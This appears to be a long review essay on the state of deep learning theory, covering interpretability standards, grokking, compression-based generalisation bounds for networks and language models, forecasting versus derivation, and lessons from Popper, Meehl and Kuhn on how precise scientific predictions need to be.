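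Later work has confirmed that induction heads exist but found that they matter less than first thought. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that when a language model picks up a task from a few examples, it relies mainly on a different kind of head, which encodes the task. Many of these heads began as induction heads earlier in training. Theorists have built mathematical models of how induction heads form. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to improvements in state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

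The concession by Simon and colleagues hardly applies to induction heads, which are unusually easy to measure because continuing a repeated pattern does not depend on meaning. It applies much more to a feature that is supposed to represent deception, for example, because a researcher has to decide which texts count as deceptive before measuring anything.

### Toy models and rough agreement

Some researchers who study training also think it is too early to insist on exact laws. Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, argues that the field first needs to discover many more phenomena. He blames the shortage partly on publishing, because researchers can publish a phenomenon if it improves performance or makes a good story, and to make a good story it has to be very surprising or present in many settings. He says he has discarded many of his own observations because he couldn't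 turn them into papers.

Liu wants people to share smaller, less finished results. He recommends toy models that anyone can run on an ordinary computer, and wants researchers to describe them from as many angles as possible. He says the results should give new insight, and that for this "qualitative is sufficient, quantitative is even better".

In *Physics of AI – How to Begin* (2026), Liu counts something as understood if his predictions are "broadly consistent" with new experiments. Sometimes he is satisfied if the trends match, and sometimes he wants the numbers to match too. His example of the stricter standard is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after a long delay, suddenly learns to handle new ones. He and his co-authors found that the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, γ, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every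 step.

A short calculation leads to the same rule. If nothing else affected the weights, their overall size would shrink from its starting value w₀ according to

w(t) = w₀·e^(−γt)

with time measured in suitable units. If the network starts to generalise when the weights reach some smaller size, w_c, the delay is

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

In this calculation, the delay scales as the weight decay to the power −1, so doubling the weight decay halves the delay. The result is semi-quantitative because it gives the exponent but can't give the length of the delay without a value for w_c.

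Liu's standard is stricter than the signal of structure in one respect, because it requires a prediction about a new experiment. It is looser than the standard in learning mechanics, where Simon and colleagues want an unambiguous test of every major development. Liu says how far to go depends largely on a researcher's personality and taste. That seems reasonable for choosing what to work on next, but it would not help two researchers who disagree about whether a prediction has failed.

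In *Physics of AI*, a talk at Microsoft Research, Bubeck recommends a similar combination of controlled experiments and toy mathematical models, with reasoning that is not fully rigorous. In one example, researchers watch transformers learn to solve simple systems of equations. In another, he analyses how a two-layer network develops neurons that respond only above a threshold, and connects this to the edge of stability.

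Toy models are useful only if they reveal something about large ones. In *What's the difference*, Liu accepts that a phenomenon in a small model may become less visible in a large one. He says he is betting that other phenomena will become more prominent or turn into something new, and that he would side more firmly with those who put their faith in scale if every phenomenon became less visible.

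### When an interpretation is wrong

The main objection to qualitative research is that people see patterns that a controlled test would not confirm. Olah and Jermyn agree that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" in this kind of work. The mistake is often in how people label what they see. A neuron that seems to detect dogs might instead detect fur, and the photographs that activate it most could look the same in either case.

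In 2026, Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent claims that some feature of a prompt causes a model to behave in a certain way, along with output from interpretability tools to help it predict whether each claim was true. The output helped in some cases, but in others it omitted the relevant information or misled the agent. It nearly always described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. The agent had to guess this from correlations, often after reading thousands of irrelevant tokens.

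The judge in this test was an AI agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. But a person reading the same output would also have to infer the cause from correlations. The problem matters in practice because Anthropic often uses tools like these when it evaluates its models.

Defenders of qualitative work can reply that researchers can test their interpretations by changing a model's features and observing the result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features that seemed to represent Texas, active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the Texas label had been wrong, it would be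 hard to explain why the replacement produced Sacramento.

This is strong evidence about one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they present a biased sample of cases, and that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An experiment of this kind can confirm an interpretation, but it cannot show how many other interpretations would pass the same test.

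### Calls for firmer foundations

Many people within interpretability want stricter standards too. Simon and colleagues say that calls for rigorous foundations are growing, citing Sharkey et al. (2025), Joshi et al. (2026) and Greenspan et al. (2026). A common complaint is that researchers often support a claim with evidence for a different one. For example, a researcher may be able to decode a fact from a network's activity even though the network doesn't use it. To show that the network uses the fact, the researcher has to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

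*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) builds this requirement into its definition of the field, counting an explanation as mechanistic only if it is causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. People now judge models mostly by what they do, using benchmark scores and similar measures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that trustworthy interpretability could also let them judge models by why they do it.

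None of these demands requires a numerical law. Simon and colleagues suggest that mathematics could help by testing four assumptions that interpretability relies on: that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that researchers can trace features and circuits to particular parts of the network, that each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that complicated mechanisms are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when each assumption holds. The three-feature example depends on features being rare, and the same network would make errors on most of its inputs if they were common.

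## Two other standards: proved guarantees and fitted forecasts

Many learning theorists want a proved guarantee that a network which does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones, even if the guarantee is far from exact. Many engineers would settle for an accurate forecast, whether or not anyone can derive it.

### How a generalisation bound works

For a network h that sorts images into categories, the training error, R̂(h), is the fraction of the n training images that it misclassifies. Its true error, R(h), is the probability that it misclassifies a new image from the same source. The *generalisation gap* is R(h) − R̂(h). A generalisation bound is a theorem that the gap is below a stated value with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of training images, where δ is small.

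The bounds that work best for large networks rely on compression. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an elementary proof of one, and a simplified version goes as follows.

Suppose first that someone chose the network before seeing any of the images. The training images are then a fair sample of its mistakes, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is too low by t or more:

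P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

In practice, training selects a network because it does well on those particular images, so the sample is no longer fair. The remedy is to make the guarantee cover every network that training could have selected. If each of them fits in a file of C bits, in a format that someone fixed beforehand, there are at most 2^C of them. The chance that at least one has a misleading training error is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

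2^C · e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound:

gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Wilson's version allows files of different lengths, which adds 2 ln C to the top of the fraction. For a file of 100,000 bits, this adds 23 to about 69,000, which makes almost no difference.

Let n be 1,000,000 and δ be 0.05. A network that compresses to 100,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19. If it gets 3% of the training images wrong, a theorist can say with 95% confidence that it will get fewer than 22% of new images wrong. With ten equally common categories, guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so the bound is informative. But suppose the network actually gets 5% of new images wrong. The real gap is then 0.02, and the bound is about nine times too large. To prove that the gap is at most 0.02 at the same compressed size, the theorist would need about 87 million training images.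 With only a million, the network would have to compress to about 1,150 bits.

A file of 1,000,000 bits weakens the bound to 0.59. If there are only two equally common categories, guessing is wrong half the time, so this guarantee is worthless, or *vacuous*, as theorists call it. A million bits is one bit per image, so if the labels were decided by coin tosses, a network could memorise them all. It would get every training image right and half of the new ones wrong, so its gap would be 0.5, and no valid bound for files of that size could be lower. A network that used its million bits to learn something real gets the same bound, even if its true gap is tiny.

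### Whether bounds already explain generalisation

Wilson thinks that bounds of this kind already explain much of what people find mysterious about deep learning. Networks often have more weights than training examples, yet they do not overfit as textbooks warned they would. They can learn random labels perfectly, but they generalise well when the labels are real. As networks grow, their test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Wilson says none of this is unique to neural networks, and that researchers had described double descent by 1989.

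Some older theories base their bounds on everything a network's architecture could have learned. An architecture that can fit random labels can fit almost anything, so those theories give it a vacuous bound. The compression bound depends only on the network that training produced and the size of its compressed file.

Wilson illustrates the idea with a polynomial containing powers of x up to 150. The fitting procedure penalises the coefficient of each power twice as heavily as the one before. The polynomial is flexible enough to fit pure noise, but the penalty makes it follow a simple curve whenever one fits the data. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, meaning a preference for simple solutions that does not rule out complicated ones. He thinks large networks have one too.

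The bound is easy to calculate. A researcher trains a network, compresses it, and puts its training error and compressed file size into the formula. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and co-authors used a bound from this family on a network with millions of weights. They proved, with at least 95% confidence, that it would misclassify no more than 16.6% of new images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Bounds can also become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks often compress into smaller files. This fits the second fall in error in double descent, where larger networks match the training data about equally well but compress better.

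A network that fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but nobody knows the file size until they have trained the network and measured it. Wilson accepts that it is an open question why larger networks compress better. Simon and colleagues think that some picture of learning as compression will probably turn out to be right, and that the main thing left to explain is how the architecture and the training process produce the compression.

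Wilson gives the training process a smaller role. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. If that held in general, generalisation would depend mostly on the architecture and the data, and the path the weights take during training would matter much less than Simon and colleagues suppose. But random guessing is too slow for large networks, so this evidence can only come from small problems.

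Simon and colleagues would still prefer an accurate prediction of the average case to a loose bound, which is a poor guide for choosing between networks. A bound is also hard to test in Meehl's sense. It is a theorem, so when its assumptions hold, an experiment can show how loose it is but has almost no chance of refuting it.

### Guarantees for language models

Early bounds for language models counted each document as one training example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. To get a useful bound, researchers had to compress the models so severely that they barely worked. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which gave them far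 more examples and let them compress less. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

These newer guarantees cover only a fresh draw of the next token after each passage in the training data, whereas users care about whole texts that the model has never seen. Finzi and colleagues say that researchers still need to understand how the two are connected.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case. They assume 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter after compression. The model's complexity, 𝒞, is then its compressed size divided by the number of tokens, or about 1/9 in natural-logarithm units, called *nats*. The bound on the loss is

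training loss + 𝒞 ln V + √(2𝒞) + Σ√𝒞 + q

where V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and q is the loss added by compression. The √(2𝒞) term is the cost of mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions, so that no single token can produce an enormous loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the four added terms are about 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1, for a total of about 1.8.

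The training loss in this example is about 2, so the guarantee is that the test loss is at most about 3.8. Random guessing would give about 11. A loss of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 7 equally likely tokens, compared with 45 tokens for a loss of 3.8 and 50,000 for random guessing. The guarantee therefore rules out a wide range of worse results. But Finzi and colleagues note that the actual gap between training and test loss is usually extremely small in models that see their data only once or a few times, so most of the gap the bound allows is slack.

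The title of their paper says that larger models "provably generalize better", but they proved only that an upper limit on the gap falls as models grow. The gap itself could still rise for a while beneath that limit. In the main version of the limit, the two largest terms do not shrink with size. A second version uses the shape of a model's loss curve to estimate how much information the model has absorbed. This limit falls steadily with size, but it was looser than the first for every model they tested. Finzi and colleagues concede that the loss curve is evidence that a model is simple but does not explain why it is.

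Some bounds are non-vacuous only by a narrow margin. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a measured loss of 7.37 bits. The bound on its loss is 14.84 bits, slightly below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

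*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also objects that many of these guarantees apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. For example, Lotfi and colleagues' bound for the LLaMA2 family covers versions compressed to only two bits per weight.

Guarantees can be much tighter if researchers need to compress only what training has changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with a four-billion-parameter language model and trained it further, rewarding it whenever an automatic check found its answer correct. Here, C counts only the bits needed to turn the starting model into the finished one. Ordinary methods still changed too much, so Zhu and colleagues used the further-trained model as a teacher and trained a second copy of the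 starting model to imitate it, adjusting only a small set of numbers and rounding each to one of five levels. This copy kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the copy's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's. In three of the four subjects, the penalty for the size of the update was 7 or 8 points. By the formula, this implies an update of several thousand bits, or about a kilobyte at most. The guarantee holds only if users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the training data. Nobody has shown that the method works for much larger models.

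Zhu and colleagues see these bounds as a way to verify a model before anyone relies on it. But someone who wants only a certificate can get one more easily by setting aside, say, 10,000 examples and never using them to train or choose the model. For those examples, the first step of the proof is enough, and the penalty is about 0.012 at 95% confidence, however large the model is. The compression bound lets every example go into training, but otherwise the main reason to want one is that it helps explain why the model generalises, which a test score alone cannot do.

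### Forecasts without derivations

The computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses a very different standard in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. He begins with a 2001 essay in which the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. In the first, statisticians fit a simple model of how the data arose and try to learn from the model's parts. In the second, they make no assumptions about where the data came from and use whatever predicts best, however complicated. Breiman thought the first culture had too much influence and had led to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

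Another statistician, Bradley Efron, replied that the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He later conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me", because pure prediction had come to dominate the field.

Barak thinks the right choice depends on the purpose. A doctor estimating a patient's risk of a disease from genetic data should use the most accurate model available, but a biologist who wants to pick a few genes to study in the laboratory needs a model simple enough to understand. Astronomers faced a similar choice. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's first model did. But Copernicus's model was simple enough for Kepler to improve, and Newton later explained the laws that Kepler found.

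Breiman was writing about models of data, but his argument also applies to theories of training. A company deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs to know what loss the run will reach. If a fitted scaling law predicts this reliably, the company has no immediate use for a derivation.

Scaling laws do not belong entirely to Breiman's second culture, though, because a formula with five constants is hardly a black box. It is closer to Kepler's laws than to Ptolemy's system. People can rely on such a formula today and still hope that somebody will derive it, but they disagree about whether the derivation would be worth the effort.

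The history of neural networks gives some support to those who doubt it. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued from statistical theory that networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. They reasoned that a model flexible enough to learn the important features would need too much data, so designers would have to build those features in by hand. Barak calls them completely wrong. Engineers who ignored the theory and tried larger networks did much better. Wilson argues that a flexible model with a strong preference for simple solutions can escape the supposed trade-off. In his view, the theory was sound, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

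Nguyen (2026), however, observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions based on observed regularities in deep learning usually apply only to closely related settings. Few of these regularities apply as broadly as the law of gravity, which covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. They can also be fragile. Nguyen cites studies in which different implementations of the same algorithm performed very differently, and others in which the best algorithm changed when researchers widened the range of experiments.

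The main weakness of the forecasting standard is that the error bars on a fitted curve come from the scatter in earlier runs, so they give little warning that new conditions will break the pattern. A derivation has explicit assumptions, and an engineer can check whether they still hold. This difference hardly matters for a run that closely resembles earlier ones, but it matters much more when the architecture or the data are new.

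### Whether a compact theory exists

Barak strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists, and thinks that different aspects of it need different kinds of explanation. In his view, training a large model is more like teaching a student than fitting a curve. He mentions a training log from Meta in which engineers switched to a different optimisation algorithm partway through a run, and considered replacing one of the network's basic mathematical functions. The update equation does not include decisions like these, so it does not account for everything that determined the result.

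A more radical doubt comes from *computational irreducibility*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running them. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells. In one, Rule 30, each cell's colour in the next row depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the first row has a single black cell, the column below it soon looks random. There seems to be no faster way to find the colour of the column's millionth cell than to work through all the rows.

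Training might be like this. The training code is already a short recipe for making the network from the data, but following it means training the network. A theory therefore has to be quicker than training as well as short.

But a process can be irreducible in its details and still have predictable totals. About half the cells in the middle column of Rule 30 turn out to be black, so the number of black cells in a few thousand roughly predicts the number in the next few thousand. In Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers, a tiny disturbance likewise changed the final weights greatly but the performance very little. Sceptics would therefore have to argue for irreducibility separately for each quantity. The argument looks weak for test loss, which follows smooth curves. It is stronger for which shortcuts a model has learned, because nobody has found comparable regularities there.

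The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* takes a milder position. When a reader assumes that some theory must account for the success of large models, the reviewer asks why anyone should expect an adequate explanation to exist. The models' success does not by itself imply that there is one. The regularities are better evidence, but only for the quantities that show them.

### How well the replies to sceptics hold up

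Simon and colleagues answer several doubts of this kind. One is that competent people have worked on the theory for decades without finding it. They reply that deep learning became successful only recently, and that some phenomena, such as the growing similarity between the representations of large models, appeared only in the last few years of scaling. They add that the field has also attracted people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience, and that most sciences took several decades to develop.

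These points explain why earlier theorists had less to work with, but they would be just as true of a field that was going to fail. The reviewer adds that sophisticated mathematics is not a sign of progress, because theorists in 2016 also had plenty of it, and it turned out to be even less relevant than today's. A growing list of derived predictions confirmed by experiment would be far more convincing.

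Another doubt is that theorists understand only systems that are very primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that reaching language models will take considerable time. In the meantime, they expect "local theories" of particular components to be useful. Their examples include rules for adjusting settings as models grow, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and new optimisers that came partly from theory. This answer is reasonable, because engineers can use a rule for the learning rate without a theory of the whole model. But it is also much less ambitious, since a collection of such rules would not form the single picture that learning mechanics aims for.

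The best example, the theory behind the rules for adjusting settings, is also less complete than it sounds. It describes what happens as width grows without limit, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully explain how well the rules work at the widths engineers use. The reviewer thinks the toy models of superposition have done more for practice than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques that came from them.

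Some sceptics think theorists should study data rather than networks. A commenter on the review argues that theories of learning are now quite good but explain little about the most advanced models, which suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. A theory of data barely exists. People can easily see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than designing a jet turbine, but the commenter doubts that anyone could work this out in advance from the mathematical form of the three tasks. The reviewer replies that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

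Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary, and the compression bound supports this claim. The same architecture can learn real labels or random ones, but it can be compressed well only when the labels are real, so the data must be part of the explanation. They suggest that theorists might describe the relevant structure of a dataset with a model whose constants are fitted empirically. A prediction that used those constants would not come from first principles alone, which is a drawback for the kind of theory they want. It could still be a severe test of the theory, provided that nobody adjusted the constants to match the training result.

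The last doubt is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts about how useful current theory is. The claim about breakthroughs is a forecast about a field that is moving very fast, and Simon and colleagues offer little evidence for it.

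Their point about oversight is stronger, but it supports having a theory that people can understand, whoever writes it. If AI systems produce one, people will need ways to check it without trusting its source. A proof checker can verify a bound, and an experimenter can test a predicted number on a new training run, but a persuasive account in words would be much harder to check.

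## What other sciences show about precision

A wrong theory can pass a numerical test, because some exact numbers are easy to get right. Physics gives good reasons to want exact predictions, but some branches of physics manage with very rough ones, and some biologists have deliberately given up precision.

### When an exact prediction is a hard test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory has content only to the extent that it rules things out. The claim that every planet moves in an ellipse rules out a square orbit. The claim that every planet moves in a circle also rules out every ellipse that isn't a circle, so it is more precise and easier to refute. Popper thought scientists should prefer theories that are easier to refute, even though such theories are more likely to be wrong, as the claim about circles is.

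An invented example shows how much the risk is worth. Suppose an experiment can give any result from 0 to 10, and a rival account treats all of these results as equally likely. One theory predicts a result above 5. Another predicts 4 ± 0.2, or anything from 3.8 to 4.2. If the rival account is right, "above 5" will pass by luck half the time and "4 ± 0.2" only 4% of the time. Suppose too that a true theory passes its test with probability 0.95, and that a researcher gives each theory a 10% chance of being true beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a theory is true after it passes is

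0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × q)

where q is the probability of passing by luck.

| Prediction | Chance of passing by luck | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 4 ± 0.2 | 4% | 73% | 0.6% |
| A value from 2 to 6, chosen after the result, ± 0.2 | 44% | 19% | 1.0% |
| A value from 0 to 10, chosen after the result | 100% | 10% | Failure is impossible |

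A failed prediction nearly rules out any theory that can fail, but a successful one supports a theory far more if the prediction was exact. Popper denied that evidence can make a theory probable, so he would have accepted the column about luck and rejected the two columns about belief.

The last two rows describe a theory with an adjustable constant. If the theorist can adjust the constant after seeing the result to get any prediction between 2 and 6, a pass is worth hardly more than a pass for "above 5". If the constant can produce any value, a pass is worth nothing, even though the published agreement may look just as close. The theorist can recover the advantage of a precise prediction by using one experiment to fix the constant and then predicting the result of another, as Ajroldi and colleagues did with their scaling law.

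The strength of the test also depends on what the rival account predicts. Suppose a simple extrapolation from earlier results already puts the value between 3.5 and 4.5. The prediction 4 ± 0.2 would then pass by luck 40% of the time, and a success would raise the researcher's belief only to 21%. A derived prediction of a language model's loss is a similarly weak test if a fitted curve already forecasts the same loss. For a stronger test, its author would have to predict something for which the theory and the curve give different values, such as the effect of a change in architecture.

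By the same reasoning, a prediction without a number can be a very hard test. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a French Academy of Sciences prize. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. If the spot had a 2% chance of appearing under the rival theory, in which light consists of particles, Arago's result would raise the probability of the wave theory from 10% to 84%.

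Evidence from directional predictions can also accumulate. Five successful predictions like "above 5" raise a belief from 10% to 73%, the same as one successful prediction of "4 ± 0.2", provided that a lucky success in one test does not make another in the next more likely. Olah and colleagues' seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors are convincing in large part because they accumulate in this way, though they are not fully independent. A neuron that responds to artificial curves would probably respond to photographs of curves too, whatever the cause of its response.

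### Why better experiments can make a test easier

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) pointed out the paradox that better measurements make theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology.

Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Paul Meehl argued that two groups almost never have exactly equal averages, because nearly everything about people is connected to everything else. He and David Lykken compared 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs. With enough data, a psychologist will therefore find a difference between almost any two groups, and it will be in the predicted direction half the time even if the theory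 is worthless.

A physicist typically predicts a value and tests whether the measurement differs from it by more than the experimental error. More data and better instruments shrink that error, which makes a false theory easier to detect. Meehl (1990) called theories strong if they lead to numerical predictions and weak if they predict only a direction or an association.

The paradox also affects research on neural networks, because nearly any change to the settings will change the average loss at least slightly. The loss of the 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between repeated runs. Suppose that two settings for this model differ by 0.001 in their true average loss. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.005, so an experimenter would probably not detect the difference. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard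 error would be about 0.0004. A theorist who had guessed which setting was better by tossing a coin would then have about a 40% chance of a statistically significant success, approaching 50% with still more runs. But for a theorist who had predicted the value of the average loss, the test would be 14 times as strict as with five runs. Nobody would train a model of that size 2,000 times, but people can easily train very small networks that many times.

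Meehl thought it would be unrealistic for psychologists to prematurely build theories that predict exact values, and he called the situation "nobody's fault". He was much more critical of researchers who explained away each failed prediction by blaming some secondary assumption, such as the reliability of a measure. Exact predictions do not prevent this, since a neural network theorist whose predicted number is wrong can still blame the size of the network.

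### How scientists decide what counts as agreement

No experiment gives quite the number that theory predicts, which Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, jokingly called the fifth law of thermodynamics. Scientists therefore need to know how large a discrepancy they can accept, a question Kuhn discussed in his 1961 paper *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*.

Textbooks often print a theory's predictions in one column and the measurements in another. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) reproduces an example from Kuhn in which the predictions are 1.414, 1.732 and 2.236, and the measurements are 1.418, 1.725 and 2.237. The largest discrepancy is 0.4%. Kuhn thought such a table shows students what their profession accepts as "reasonable agreement", though most readers would assume it shows the theory is right. His reason was that students have no outside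 standard for judging whether 0.4% is good or bad.

How closely scientists expect theory to match measurement varies greatly between fields. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, quote two of Kuhn's examples. Physicists who measured the wavelengths of light given off by atoms expected theory and experiment to agree in the first six or eight digits. Astronomers studying how bright stars are were often satisfied if theory and observation agreed to within a factor of ten.

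The electron is a more extreme case. In 2023, Gerald Gabrielse's group measured the strength of its magnetism, in standard units, as 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The theoretical value agrees to about one part in a trillion. But even this prediction depends on a measured constant, the strength of the electromagnetic force, which other physicists find from separate experiments on atoms. The best of those experiments disagree, which now limits how closely anyone can test the theory.

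The omission by Simon and colleagues of any statement about how close is close enough therefore seems more a sign of a young field than an oversight. Other theorists have not yet published enough tables comparing predictions with measurements for a standard to emerge. Roberts and Yaida's book did not contribute to one, because it leaves out such comparisons.

Kuhn also described how physicists narrow the gap once they have a standard. Newton's theory describes an ideal pendulum, but the string of a real one has weight and stretches, and air slows the bob. Physicists needed a great deal of skilled work to reduce these effects or allow for them. They can usually explain a discrepancy in a similar way, but one they can't explain can lead to a discovery. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted.

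Most of these excuses don't apply to training. A computer carries out the update equation exactly, apart from rounding error, so nothing corresponds to air resistance. If a theory gives the wrong sharpness for a full-batch run, the error probably comes from the theorist's approximations. This makes small discrepancies more informative than they were for Newton's followers, who had to spend years finding out whether their apparatus was at fault.

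Stated uncertainties can be too small even in careful work. In 1929, the physicist Raymond Birge compared measurements of the speed of light. One experiment gave 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second, and another gave 299,700 ± 30. The modern value is about 299,792, so the second result was wrong by about three times its stated uncertainty. A third result, 299,710 ± 30, became 299,790 ± 10 after Birge reprocessed the data. An uncertainty calculated from the scatter of repeated measurements does not include mistakes that affect every measurement. The error bars on a fitted scaling law have the same weakness if, for example, all the small models in the fit used a poorly chosen learning rate.

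### Whether qualitative work comes first

Kuhn thought that measurement seldom leads straight to laws. In a passage reprinted in *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he wrote that to discover a quantitative regularity, "one must normally know what regularity one is seeking". His example was chemistry before John Dalton, who proposed in the early nineteenth century that elements combine in simple ratios of whole atoms. Chemists had already measured the weights of elements in many compounds, but the results were complicated and inconsistent. With Dalton's theory, they knew what to look for and could improve their methods until the ratios appeared.

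This gives some support to Olah and Jermyn's view that researchers can quantify too early, but it also shows how a theory can shape the evidence for it. Kuhn compared what happened after Dalton to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bloor notes that Kuhn thought scientists need a theory before they can make refined measurements, but not before they can do experiments.

The edge of stability fits Kuhn's description well. Without the calculation for the simple bowl, someone who saw the sharpness level off near 200 would have had little reason to think the number meant anything. Scaling laws fit less well because experimenters established them without a theory that gave the exponents. But the experimenters still had to guess that the curve might be a power law and plot it on logarithmic axes.

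### Where the comparison with physics holds

Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence that a theory of training is emerging and pair each with examples from physics. Some of these parallels are much closer than others.

**Parameters that predict behaviour.** Physicists often combine several properties of a system into one number that predicts what it will do. The Reynolds number for a fluid in a pipe is

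Re = vd/ν

where v is the average speed, d is the width of the pipe, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For water at room temperature, ν is about one millionth of a square metre per second. In a pipe 2 centimetres wide, water moving at 5 centimetres per second has a Reynolds number of 1,000 and flows smoothly. At 50 centimetres per second, the number is 10,000 and the flow is normally turbulent. The change usually comes at around 2,000, for oil and air as well as for water.

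Physicists can tell from the equations which quantities to combine, but they found the threshold for turbulence by experiment, beginning with Osborne Reynolds's work in 1883. The threshold is also not sharp. Experimenters have prevented turbulence at much higher values by using very smooth pipes and carefully calming the water beforehand.

In training, the product of the learning rate and the sharpness plays a similar role. It has no units, and its threshold is 2. The theory of training is ahead in this respect, because the 2 comes from a calculation. But an engineer knows the speed of the water and the width of the pipe in advance, while the sharpness changes during training. Nobody can yet calculate it beforehand for a realistic network. This is probably still the closest of the five comparisons.

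**Infinite limits.** Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming an infinite number of molecules, and they agree on how to take the limit. They increase the number of molecules and the volume together, so that the density stays the same.

For neural networks, theorists have to choose between limits that give different kinds of behaviour. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons, with its output multiplied by a constant, learns to imitate a network of three. When the constant is 0.1, the larger network's weights grow and line up with the directions of the three neurons, which theorists call *rich* training. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls, and theorists call this *lazy* training. Simon and colleagues compare rich training to bending metal so far that its internal structure changes, and lazy training to bending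 it only slightly, so that it keeps its structure.

Theorists now largely agree that the rich limit is the better one for width. For depth, they can scale each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or 1/√depth, and realistic networks reach different solutions in the two cases. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit is more important. The comparison with the physics of gases therefore holds for the method of taking limits, but it doesn't show which limit to choose.

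**Solvable examples.** Simon and colleagues compare simplified networks to the harmonic oscillator, which is a weight on an ideal spring, and to the hydrogen atom. The oscillator is useful far beyond springs because almost any system close to a stable resting point behaves like an oscillator. Physicists can calculate how wrong this approximation is. The oscillator formula for a pendulum's period is off by about 0.05% if the pendulum swings 5 degrees to each side, and by about 15% at 90 degrees.

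Linearising a network in its weights, which means keeping only the first two terms of its Taylor series in the weights, has a similar justification. The approximation is accurate as long as the weights stay close enough to where they started. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this is nearly true when engineers fine-tune a language model, or train a finished model a little further. For ordinary training, linearisation is often a poor approximation because it leaves out feature learning, so it tends to exaggerate how many examples a network needs.

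Theorists can also make a network linear in its inputs by removing every nonlinear step, so that the output is the input multiplied by a series of matrices. These deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. But there is no general formula for the error from applying a result about linear networks to an ordinary one.

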